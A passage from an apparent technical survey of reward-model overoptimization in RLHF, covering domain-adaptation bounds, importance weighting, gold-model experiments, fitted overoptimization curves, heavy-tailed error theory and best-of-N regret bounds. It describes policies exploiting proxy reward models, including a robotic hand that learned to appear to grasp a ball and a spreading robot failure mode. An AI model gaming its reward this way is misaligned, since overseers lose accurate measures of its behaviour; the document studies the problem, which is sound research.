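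Estimating the divergence doesn't require preference labels. The usual method is to train a classifier to tell which dataset a pair came from. If the classifier is wrong on a share e of a balanced sample, the estimate of ½ d(S, T) is 1 − 2e. An error rate of 50%, the same as guessing, gives 0, and an error rate of 10% gives 0.8. For the theorem to hold, the classifiers considered must be able to pick out every set of pairs on which two models in H can disagree. Simpler classifiers can underestimate the divergence, so the result may no longer be an upper bound.

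Estimating the joint error, λ, requires labels from the target dataset. A developer can train one model on both datasets and add its two held-out error rates, which gives an upper bound on λ, apart from sampling error. But with those target labels, the developer could also measure the reward model's target error directly.

### Two worked cases

Suppose the network can distinguish source prompts from target prompts. For any reward model r, let r′ give the same scores on source prompts and negated scores on target prompts. Apart from ties, the two models never disagree on the source and always disagree on the target. Half the divergence is therefore 1, and the bound exceeds 100% whenever the source error or the joint error is above zero.

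Real datasets come close to this case. If a classifier could separate two preference datasets as reliably as the word-frequency classifier in *Style over Substance* separated its seven systems, half the divergence would be about 0.99. Forum posts about mathematics should be easy to tell apart from chatbot conversations, so the bound would be vacuous for the mathematics board, even though that board's model transferred well. The divergence includes every difference that some pair of models in the class could use, even if the trained model ignores it.

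When two groups of annotators label the same pairs but disagree on a fraction q of them, the divergence is 0 because the pairs are identical. On each disputed pair, any model is wrong for exactly one of the groups, so the sum of its two error rates is at least q. The joint error is therefore at least q, and more data from either group can't reduce it. A model that predicted one group perfectly would have an error of exactly q on the other. Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers disagreed on about 37% of pairs, so a model that predicted the crowdworkers perfectly would be wrong on about 37% of the researchers' labels.

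Random disagreement adds to the joint error even if the two groups have the same preferences. At 73% agreement, the lowest possible error on each source is between 16% and 27%, so the best possible model's joint error is at least 32% and may be as high as 54%. Adding a source error of at least 16% raises the bound to at least 48%, before adding divergence.

In InstructGPT, reward models were 2.8 points less accurate at predicting the preferences of labelers who hadn't contributed training data than those of labelers who had. If labelers within each group agree 72.6% of the time, label noise alone would make the joint error term in the domain-adaptation bound at least 33 points, about twelve times the measured drop in accuracy.

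### Whether the terms rank pairs of datasets

A bound that is too large could still be useful if it ranked transfers correctly. Lin and colleagues didn't measure the divergence or joint error of their datasets, but their results allow a partial test of this. The next table uses the explicit models from the first table, and its last column compares each model with one trained on the target dataset.

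| Training data and target | Source error | Target error | Increase | Loss against a model trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to Arena | 29.6% | 32.7% | 3.1 points | 6.8 points |
| Arena to Anthropic | 25.9% | 45.8% | 20.0 points | 16.3 points |
| Anthropic to UltraFeedback | 29.6% | 36.1% | 6.5 points | 13.8 points |
| UltraFeedback to Anthropic | 22.3% | 42.0% | 19.8 points | 12.4 points |
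| Arena to UltraFeedback | 25.9% | 33.8% | 7.9 points | 11.5 points |
| UltraFeedback to Arena | 22.3% | 25.6% | 3.4 points | −0.3 points |

The divergence and the joint error are the same in both directions, so they allow the same increase in error from Anthropic's data to Arena as from Arena to Anthropic's data. The measured increases are 3 and 20 points, respectively. A valid bound has to allow at least 20 points in both directions, so these two terms can't predict which direction is harder. Some of the asymmetry comes from the difficulty of the test sets, since every model not trained on Anthropic's dialogues did badly on them. The last column partly corrects for difficulty, but the directions still differ widely for two of the three pairs.

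The source error does depend on direction, and it is a slightly better guide to accuracy. UltraFeedback had the lowest source error, followed by Arena and Anthropic's data. Average accuracy on the three datasets that none of the models had trained on followed the same order, at 64.8%, 61.9% and 61.2%. However, the last two are nearly tied, and there are only three training sets. Source error also reflects label noise in the source data, which is a poor guide to transfer.

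The terms also do not explain the advantage of explicit over implicit models. If the hypothesis class H includes both kinds, the divergence and joint error are the same for both, so two models with equal source error get the same bound. Lin and colleagues found a consistent accuracy gap between such models on other datasets.

Pukdee and colleagues used fixed embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to train four linear reward layers, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different dataset. They tested all four on the same UltraFeedback pairs, which they had relabeled with a strong reward model. For each training set, they computed the size of the score differences and connectivity, a measure of how well the training comparisons cover those in the test distribution. Connectivity helped explain differences in accuracy that the score differences alone didn't.

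This is more promising than a symmetric divergence, because a broad dataset can cover a narrow one without the reverse being true. But four training sets and one target are too few to establish a ranking, and labels from a single reward model can't show the effect of disagreement among people.

### Importance weighting

If two sources differ only in which pairs occur, and annotators would label any given pair the same way in both, a developer can correct for the difference during training. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each comparison by

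w = P_T(pair) / P_S(pair),

the ratio of the pair's probabilities in the target and the source. Suppose pairs of long responses make up 20% of the source and 60% of the target. Each such pair gets a weight of 3, and every other pair gets a weight of 0.5. The weighted average loss on the source then equals, in expectation, the average loss on the target. The correction can't help with the joint error, because weighting one group's labels doesn't reveal another group's preferences.

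Ackermann and colleagues applied this method to the shift that occurs when a language model trains against the reward. Both probabilities are available in that case, since they come from the language model before and after training. The weight of a comparison is

w = π(y | x) π(y′ | x) / ( π₀(y | x) π₀(y′ | x) ).

For two public datasets, developers usually can't calculate such ratios, because they don't know the probability of each prompt or have access to every model that wrote the responses.

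Their theorem limits how far the weighted model's log-loss on the new responses can exceed the lowest in its class. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess is at most

4W Rad(F) + W C √((2/n) log(2/δ)),

where W is the largest possible weight, C is the largest possible log-loss and F is the class of score differences. Without a shift, W is 1 and this is their ordinary bound for reward models. If the trained policy makes each token 10% more likely in two responses of 100 tokens, the weight is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. The second term then grows from 0.09 nats, in the earlier example with 100,000 comparisons, to about 16 million.

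The largest weight can be a rare extreme, but the variance of the weights also grows quickly. A set of n weighted comparisons is roughly as informative as n / E[w²] unweighted ones, where the average is over the source distribution. The average weight is always 1, so E[w²] is 1 when the source and target distributions are identical and larger otherwise. For text, each weight is a product of per-token ratios. If each token multiplies E[w²] by 1.01, 100,000 weighted comparisons are about as informative as 14,000 unweighted ones when each has 200 response tokens, and about as informative as 5 when each has 1,000.

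To control this variance in their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which also introduces bias. This reduces the weight of 190 million to 1.02, so the method barely changes the relative importance of most comparisons. They also limited the weights by mixing the two distributions in the denominator.

The complete method nevertheless worked better than standard PPO. For a 1-billion-parameter summarization model, a separate reward model scored the output higher than the reference summaries 73.6% of the time with the complete method and 62.9% of the time with PPO. On two chatbot tests, the best gains were 3 to 4 points.

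Much of the improvement may come from a change to PPO's penalty rather than from weighting. PPO normally penalizes a policy for moving away from its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues reset this reference point to the current policy whenever they retrained the reward model. In single runs on the summaries, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, and changing only the reference point raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. PPO's results on this task had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between runs, so the additional benefit of weighting is uncertain.

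Stronger weights didn't clearly help either. Powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2% respectively, again from single runs. The experiments support the complete training procedure but barely test the theorem, which covers the full weights.

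## Experiments that replace the human with a gold reward model

A reward model's scores become less reliable during optimization. Measuring this with human labels is expensive because the effects are small and each measurement needs many labels. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the annotators with a fixed reward model, called the gold model. It labels the comparisons used to train a smaller proxy reward model and later scores the responses that optimization against the proxy produces.

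In these experiments, the gold model's score is the true reward by definition, and the model can score any response. Researchers can therefore measure the gap between proxy and gold reward at any degree of optimization, and find where overoptimization begins, meaning that further optimization raises proxy reward but lowers gold reward. A bound on the proxy's error covers only comparisons like those in its training data, so it can hold even when gold reward falls sharply.

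### The original experiment

The gold model and the proxies are the same as in the data sweep described earlier. The gold model is the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work, and the proxies have 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs. Gao and colleagues optimized the policy against each proxy with best-of-N sampling and, separately, with PPO. They shifted the scores so that the original policy averaged zero, and scaled gold reward to a standard deviation of 1.

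"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" measures optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized and original policies. For best-of-N sampling, it calculates this as log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 5.9 nats for N = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for N = 60,000.

For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters chose "A sponge" at N = 10, which had a gold score of 0.48. At N = 100 it chose a sentence about a tornado, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. At N = 30,000 it chose an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Gold scores for individual prompts fluctuate like this as N increases, and the curve is smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

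### The fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and found that two formulas described gold reward well:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is α − 2βd for best-of-N and α − β − β log d for reinforcement learning.

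| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the peak (d) | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward back at zero (d) | α/β | exp(α/β) |

A caption in the paper gives the highest best-of-N score as α/(2β), but that is the peak's position rather than its height.

Suppose, for illustration, that α = 0.6 and β = 0.12 for best-of-N. Gold reward then peaks at 0.75 when d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to N of about 1,400. At N = 60,000 it has dropped only to 0.70. It would return to zero at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. Best-of-N can therefore pass its peak with little visible loss of gold reward.

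If α = 0.45 and β = 0.15 for reinforcement learning, gold reward peaks at 1.1 when d = 7.4 (55 nats) and returns to zero at about 400 nats. PPO can reach divergences of this size, so the whole rise and fall can appear within one training run.

### How well the formulas predict

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-N formula after seeing data only up to N = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, and the prediction held. This is 60 times as many samples, but d grew only from 2.4 to 3.2, so the extrapolation was only about 30% in d.

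The evidence for the reinforcement-learning formula is weaker. Gao and colleagues fitted its coefficients to the early part of each run and checked them against the rest, but they had chosen the formula after seeing complete runs. The formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small amounts of optimization. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but the resulting curves extrapolated substantially worse.

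They found no satisfactory formula for proxy reward. It grew roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line fitted poorly, and extrapolated fits underestimated it at high divergence. The fitted laws therefore predict the policy's gold reward more reliably than how much the proxy will overstate it.

### Proxy size, data and policy size

With 90,000 training comparisons, the coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted all proxies, while β fell as they grew. Small changes in β have large effects because it appears in an exponent. In the example above, lowering β by 20% moves the peak from 55 to 245 nats and raises its height from 1.1 to 1.9. A developer who used the formula to decide when to stop training would need a very accurate estimate of β.

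More comparisons also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but α and β followed no clean trend with n. The paper gives no reason, but one likely cause is the threshold at about 2,000 comparisons, since no simple power law or logarithm would fit the data on both sides of it. The plotted best-of-N coefficients are also averages over proxies of different sizes, which learned at different rates. Instead of using the two coefficients, Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peak directly and found that it grew roughly as √(log n).

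Increasing the policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at which gold reward peaked or the gap between proxy and gold reward. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization.

KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing optimization methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N for the same gain. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the gold reward, so its effect on gold reward was the same as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

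### Equal held-out loss and equal robustness

Gao and colleagues also hypothesized that two proxies with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimization, whatever combination of model size and data produced that loss. If this were true, generalization bounds would be much more useful, because a theorem that predicted held-out loss would also predict how far a developer could safely optimize.

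"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared held-out loss with gold reward at N = 1,000 in best-of-N sampling, and called the result weak evidence that proxy reward models with equal loss are equally robust to optimization. Gold reward was sensitive to loss. Increasing the training data from 2,000 to 8,000 comparisons lowered held-out loss only from 0.686 to 0.655 nats, where guessing gives 0.693, yet optimization produced substantially better responses. But gold reward at N = 1,000 doesn't measure how far it would fall with more optimization, and most points in the comparison were averages over several proxies.

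In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained five proxy reward models on identical data with different random seeds. The slight differences in their held-out losses didn't predict which proxies would overoptimize under best-of-N. Some did even though the proxy with the highest loss did not. Held-out loss may therefore predict the average result of a training recipe but not the result for an individual reward model.

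The choice of test pairs also affects how well accuracy predicts optimization results. In the label-flipping experiment by Wen and colleagues, accuracy predicted PPO results best on pairs whose winning response ranked near the top by gold score and whose losing response ranked in the middle. For best-of-N, the most predictive pairs compared middling responses with poor ones. PPO moves the policy further from its starting point, so its outcome depends more on how the proxy orders very good responses, which are rare in an ordinary held-out set.

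### Noisy labels

Gao and colleagues used noise-free labels after finding that labels sampled with probabilities based on the gold scores gave noisier results. People often disagree, so Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25% of the labels flipped. They used public models: a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences, proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy.

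They reproduced the main trends for proxy size and data size. Without label noise, however, they had difficulty observing best-of-N overoptimization even with N = 12,500, so they used the noisy labels. This fits the shape of the best-of-N curve, which falls slowly after its peak.

Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels because human annotators often disagree on about that share of pairs, but this adds more noise than that level of disagreement implies. If two annotators each mislabeled 25% of pairs independently, they would agree on only 62.5% of them. A flip rate of about 15% would give 75% agreement. Coste and colleagues also flipped labels at the same rate on easy and hard pairs.

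Aouad and colleagues instead drew labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which concentrates errors on pairs with similar rewards. Of their 300,000 labels, 33.6% differed from the noiseless ones, so two annotators labeling this way would agree on between 55% and 66% of pairs. These labels are also noisier than most of the human data described earlier. The same formula for peak reward still fit, but less closely.

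Coste and colleagues mainly set out to test ensembles, which combine the scores of several proxies. Using the lowest of five scores, or subtracting a penalty when the five disagreed, eliminated visible overoptimization for best-of-N. For PPO, these methods also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the gold reward.

In an experiment in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), PPO overoptimized even when its reward was the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models. Overoptimization began earlier in that experiment than in the paper's experiments on a larger dataset, where the proxy was more accurate.

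### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in quality with DPO and similar methods, which have no separate proxy to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summary comparisons, using three of these methods and seven strengths of the constraint on KL divergence. They measured quality as the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-written ones.

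With a loose constraint, quality often peaked after training on a quarter of the data, then declined. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization under IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed difference in reward between the preferred and rejected responses.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which has the same form as the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The results therefore support a hump-shaped curve but don't show which of these two formulas describes it better.

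Held-out measures were little help in choosing a policy. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward was almost unrelated to GPT-4's preferences. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

This setup differs from a true gold-model experiment because people labeled the training comparisons and GPT-4 judged the results. Some of the measured decline could have occurred because GPT-4's judgments differed from the labelers' preferences.

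### Retraining the proxy

A developer can collect new comparisons from the optimized policy and train a new proxy. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k with the same coefficients, each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

d(α − β log d + β log k).

Splitting the optimization into k rounds therefore adds βd log k to the gold reward. In the reinforcement-learning example, four rounds would raise the gold reward at the old peak from 1.1 to 2.6.

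Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxy reward models. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero at divergences above about 200 nats. By the fourth round, gold reward stayed positive, but most methods had improved little since the third, and some overoptimization remained.

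The best results came from training each new proxy on all comparisons collected so far and restarting the policy from its original state. Continuing from the previous policy, which is closer to what the formula assumes, worked worst. The continued policies had already overoptimized, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This isn't a clean test of the formula, because each round was a full training run instead of a short step.

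### Exceptions from 2026

In the story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, proxies that reasoned before judging were more accurate on held-out pairs. But in seven of eight matched settings, the proxies that answered directly, which were also trained differently, produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating. The average difference was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons on the usual scale.

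Policy size mattered more here than in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning proxy, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130, a 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, and smaller policies at about step 460, near the end of the run. These are training steps, so the policies could still have peaked at the same KL divergence if the larger ones moved further per step.

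*CriticHack* (2026) studies robot training and judges outcomes from the simulator's state instead of with a gold reward model. As optimization continued, the robots succeeded at their task more often, but one kind of failure also became more common. An average gold score can likewise rise while a rare but serious fault spreads, so checking only for a drop in the score would miss the fault.

### What a gold model leaves out

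A gold model may resemble its proxies more than a person would. Gao and colleagues built both from GPT-3 models, and they note that correlation between reward models might keep their results from applying in real settings. If the gold model and a proxy share biases from pretraining, the gold model will favor some of the proxy's mistakes, and the experiment will understate overoptimization. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by using a Llama-based gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies built from Qwen3, but two language models may still resemble each other more than they resemble a human annotator.

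Optimization can also exploit the gold model's errors. Raychev and colleagues checked their gold model against Reddit votes on human-written stories but had no such check for stories written by an optimized policy. In one of their settings, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line.

Judgments from a second language model, with 235 billion parameters, didn't confirm the advantage of direct answers. In two of the settings, the gold ratings imply that policies trained with direct-answer proxies should win about three quarters of comparisons against those trained with reasoning proxies. The second model preferred the direct-answer policies in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a margin of error of about 11 points).

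The gap between proxy and gold reward includes neither kind of error, nor any difference between the labels people give and what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model trained on those judgments would give the hand a high score, and a proxy that did the same would count as correct.

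## Derivations of the overoptimization curve tested against the fitted curves

Gao and colleagues fitted curves in which gold reward is d(α − βd) for best-of-N sampling and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and original policies. The coefficient α sets the initial rise and β sets the later fall. Developers have to run the optimization to learn either coefficient. A successful derivation would predict both from properties of the proxy measurable beforehand, such as its held-out error.

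### A ceiling on the rise

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, explains the initial rise with a general fact about KL divergence, the entropy inequality. For any function f of a response,

average of f after optimization ≤ K + log(average of e^f before optimization).

Let f be t times the amount by which a response's reward exceeds the original average, for some positive t. If rewards were normally distributed before optimization, with standard deviation σ, the logarithm equals t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

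gain in average reward ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where the inequality becomes

gain ≤ σ√(2K), or about 1.41σd.

The upper bound also holds for rewards whose tails are lighter than those of a normal distribution. It applies to both gold and proxy reward, whatever the optimization method.

When rewards are normally distributed, best-of-N nearly reaches the ceiling. With N = 1,000, its divergence is 5.9 nats, which puts the ceiling at 3.44 standard deviations, and the best of 1,000 normal draws averages 3.24. The ideal KL-constrained policy reaches the ceiling exactly. Mroueh also proves that the usual formula for best-of-N's divergence, log N − (N − 1)/N, is in general an upper limit. The true value can be lower if a model often repeats the same response.

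PPO stays far below the ceiling. In the earlier reinforcement-learning example, gold reward peaked at 1.1 standard deviations at a KL divergence of 55 nats, where the ceiling is 10.5. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that increase KL divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward.

The inequality explains why reward can't rise faster than in proportion to d, and it limits α for best-of-N to at most 1.41 when gold reward has a standard deviation of 1. It doesn't determine the value of α, and its upper bound on reward never decreases as d grows.

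### Independent noise

Suppose, as in Wen and colleagues' formula for accuracy, that the proxy equals gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average,

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

points of gold reward. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real.

Combined with the entropy ceiling, this model gives α = 1.41ρ, where α is the number of standard deviations of gold reward an ideal policy gains per unit of d, and ρ is the correlation between proxy and gold reward. ρ is the square root of the fraction above, and Wen and colleagues' formula links it to pairwise accuracy on noise-free labels. An accuracy of 70% implies ρ = 0.59 and α = 0.83, and 80% implies ρ = 0.81 and α = 1.14.

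The reinforcement-learning results don't fit this prediction well. Larger proxies generally had lower held-out loss, so their α should have been higher, but a single α fitted proxies of every size. The mismatch isn't conclusive, because PPO's inefficient use of KL divergence could hide the effect.

The model's larger failure is that β is always zero, so gold reward rises linearly with proxy reward and never falls. Correlated noise doesn't change this as long as gold and proxy reward are jointly normal, because the average gold reward at a given proxy reward is still linear in proxy reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must violate the model's assumptions or that something else causes the observed fall. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in training, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding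 length after extra length has stopped helping. This explanation of β is plausible, but it doesn't provide a formula for β.

### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) replaces the normal noise with a heavy-tailed error, whose probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence.

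Suppose the proxy score exceeds x with probability 1/x³. Scores above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion responses. A policy that produces them 0.1% of the time raises the average proxy reward by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the original policy. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence would allow a gain of only 0.2 points. Gold reward barely changes, because 99.9% of responses are as before. A KL penalty can't prevent this, though the theorem shows only that such policies exist, not that training would find them.

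Kwa and colleagues also study a policy that picks at random among responses with proxy scores above a threshold. If the error is independent of gold reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail than gold reward, average gold reward returns to its starting value as the threshold rises. If the error is independent but light-tailed, and gold reward has no maximum, average gold reward grows without limit.

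Heavy-tailed errors can make average gold reward rise and then fall. If the errors are independent of gold reward, selection can't push the average below its starting value, because better responses are always more likely to pass a proxy threshold. But both of Gao and colleagues' formulas go below zero at high divergence, and Wolf and colleagues measured negative gold rewards in their first round of RLHF. Independent errors can't explain those results for any policy that simply favors high proxy scores.

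Scores from actual reward models also appear to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with reward models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with the larger one. The scores on the Llama texts were close to normal, and those on random sequences were mostly consistent with light tails. A search for high-scoring token sequences found one with a reward of 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, but the Llama model would almost never write it. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.02. Light-tailed proxy scores don't prove that the proxy's errors are light-tailed, but heavy-tailed errors could produce such scores only if gold reward offset the large errors.

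El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise prove that the tail of the error determines whether excessive optimization is useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and find that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both gold reward and error are light-tailed. For heavy-tailed errors, they give an example in which the rate of overoptimization is inversely proportional to the heaviness of the tail.

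### A fall proportional to KL divergence

Mroueh derives an upper limit on gold reward with the same shape as the best-of-N formula:

gold gain ≤ σ√(2K) − δK*.

The second term comes from assuming that the proxy's overestimate of gold reward grows at a rate of at least δ as a policy moves away from its starting point. Mroueh uses this to explain the measured dip, but the theorem doesn't give a value for δ. The two divergences also belong to different policies, since K is for the policy optimized for the proxy and K* is for the one that would be optimal for gold reward. The theorem covers KL-regularized reinforcement learning, for which Gao and colleagues fitted a different formula.

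A constant δ is a strong assumption. With independent normal noise, the largest δ that satisfies the condition shrinks as optimization increases. The subtracted term then grows only in proportion to d, so gold reward keeps rising, as it should in that model.

The fitted best-of-N curve gives some information about the errors behind it. Proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to d, so the gap between proxy and gold reward has one term proportional to d and another, βd², proportional to K. Errors with normal tails can't produce a term proportional to K indefinitely, because the entropy inequality limits their average to a multiple of d. Mroueh shows that slightly heavier tails, such as exponential ones, raise that limit by a term proportional to K.

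If the fitted formula held at high divergence, the errors would need roughly exponential or heavier tails. They also couldn't be independent of gold reward, because the proxy would then have the same heavy tail and its reward would grow faster than d. The largest overestimates would have to occur on bad responses. Over the measured range, which ends at d = 3.2, normal errors with a larger standard deviation could produce the same gap, so the data can't distinguish between the two kinds of error.

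### From held-out error to the gap after optimization

A bound that starts from held-out error needs a limit on how far optimization can shift the distribution of responses. Best-of-N has such a limit because it can return a response only if that response is among the N draws, and the probability of this is at most N times the response's original probability. The proxy's mean squared error can therefore grow at most N-fold, and its root-mean-square error at most √N-fold.

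Suppose the root-mean-square error on ordinary responses is 0.3 standard deviations of gold reward. With N = 1,000, proxy and gold reward can differ by at most 0.3 × √1,000 = 9.5 standard deviations on average. This bound is vacuous if both rewards are normal with a standard deviation of about 1, because each can move by only about 3.4.

The limit is this high because the proxy's entire error could come from one rare response. If a response with a probability of 0.1% is scored 9.5 points too high, it contributes 0.3² to the mean squared error. Best-of-1,000 sampling draws that response 63% of the time.

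Assumptions about the errors reduce the limit considerably. The table assumes that the errors average zero before optimization.

| What is known about the errors | Average gap at N = 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Root-mean-square size of 0.3 | At most 9.5 |
| Also normally distributed, with any relation to gold reward | At most 1.0 |
| Also independent of gold reward | 0.28 |

Measured gaps are much smaller than 9.5. On the riddle from Gao and colleagues, proxy and gold scores differed by 1.2 points at N = 100. At that N, an error of 0.3 would limit the average gap over all chosen responses to 3.0. The comparison is only rough because they don't report the squared error of their proxies. Their graph of gold against proxy reward for reinforcement learning stops at a proxy score of 1.6.

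Best-of-N sampling can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of N, but PPO has no such limit. It can raise the probability of a long response by an enormous factor because the probability ratios for each token multiply, which is also why importance weights become so large.

### Regret bounds that disagree about more samples

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, combine this growth in error with the benefit of drawing more samples. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let ε be the proxy's root-mean-square error under the original policy, and let C measure how rare good responses are. For a target response that the original policy gives 10% of the time, C is 10. Apart from constants and a logarithm, the average gold reward lost compared with the target is at most

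C/N + ε√N.

The first term falls with N because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second rises because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a response that the proxy badly overrates. The bound therefore has the right overall shape, with an interior optimum that depends on measurable quantities.

The bound turns too early, though. With C = 10 and ε = 0.1, the best N is about 34. At that point the bound permits a loss of 0.88, although rewards can differ by at most 1, and it exceeds 1 soon afterward. With noise-free labels, Coste and colleagues had difficulty observing overoptimization even at N = 12,500. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that squared error may not be the tightest measure and that their bounds may be conservative.

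They also prove that the √N growth is unavoidable in the worst case, since some problems with the same ε get that much worse. Predicting better therefore requires more information about the proxy than its average squared error.

One alternative to best-of-N limits how much any response's probability can rise, regardless of N. It subtracts a threshold from each proxy score and samples responses in proportion to what remains, giving no weight to responses below the threshold. With a suitable setting, its loss is at most about ε√C, which matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant. On grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the alternative's accuracy stayed essentially level after its initial rise.

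Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, obtain a bound that moves in the opposite direction, improving steadily with N and leveling off at a limit proportional to the proxy's largest error on any response. Both bounds can be correct because this one starts from the worst error and the other from the average squared error.

A direct argument gives a simpler and often lower limit. If no score is off by more than e, the response with the highest proxy score has a gold reward within 2e of that of the best response drawn. The limit in Aminian and colleagues' theorem multiplies e by the sum of two factors. Each factor is 1,000 if the corresponding top-scoring response has a probability of one in a million. Neither limit is much use for a language model, because nobody can measure the largest error over all possible responses.

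Aminian and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the gain in gold reward over the original policy. The bound includes a term that increases with the proxy's error, so it is higher for a worse proxy and can't explain why gold reward falls. In their experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model answered adversarial prompts and another language model judged the answers. With a weak reward model, quality declined at large N. Choosing among the samples at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, reduced the decline.

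### How much reward a set of comparisons can support

None of these derivations includes n, the number of training comparisons. Aouad and colleagues add it with a simplified model of optimization as a selection problem.

Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p, and a policy has to choose an admissible response after seeing n labeled comparisons. Their theorem limits the gain in gold reward to

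σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pn) } ).

The limit involving K is the entropy ceiling. The other comes from counting responses. The comparisons contain at most 2n different responses, and the labels carry no information about any others. On average, at most 2pn of the compared responses are admissible, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of about 2pn normal draws. If Z is the reward of that best response above the average, or zero if none is better than average, then for any positive t

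average of e^(tZ) ≤ (1 + 2pn) · e^(t²σ²/2).

By Jensen's inequality, t times the average of Z is at most the logarithm of the left side. Dividing by t and choosing the best t gives the stated limit.

The paper also constructs a dataset that nearly attains the upper limit, by comparing every pair among about √(2n) responses. These comparisons reveal the complete ranking, and the best admissible response has an average gain of about σ√(2 log(p√(2n))) for large n. The square root inside the logarithm halves the logarithm's value, so for large n the upper and lower limits differ by a factor of at most about 1.41. Bradley–Terry noise leaves the rate unchanged, but a noisy dataset may need to be larger before the rate applies.

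Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in proportion to log(pn). A smaller K would waste information in the comparisons, while a larger one risks overoptimization. Developers can't calculate this value without knowing p, which they describe as a stylized measure of how well comparisons generalize between prompts. With n = 100,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pn) is 12.2 nats if p = 1 and 5.3 nats if p = 0.001.

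### The test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using the data sweep described earlier. A 4-billion-parameter language model generated the training responses, 600 for each of up to 1,000 prompts. The evaluation used 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any N up to 8,192.

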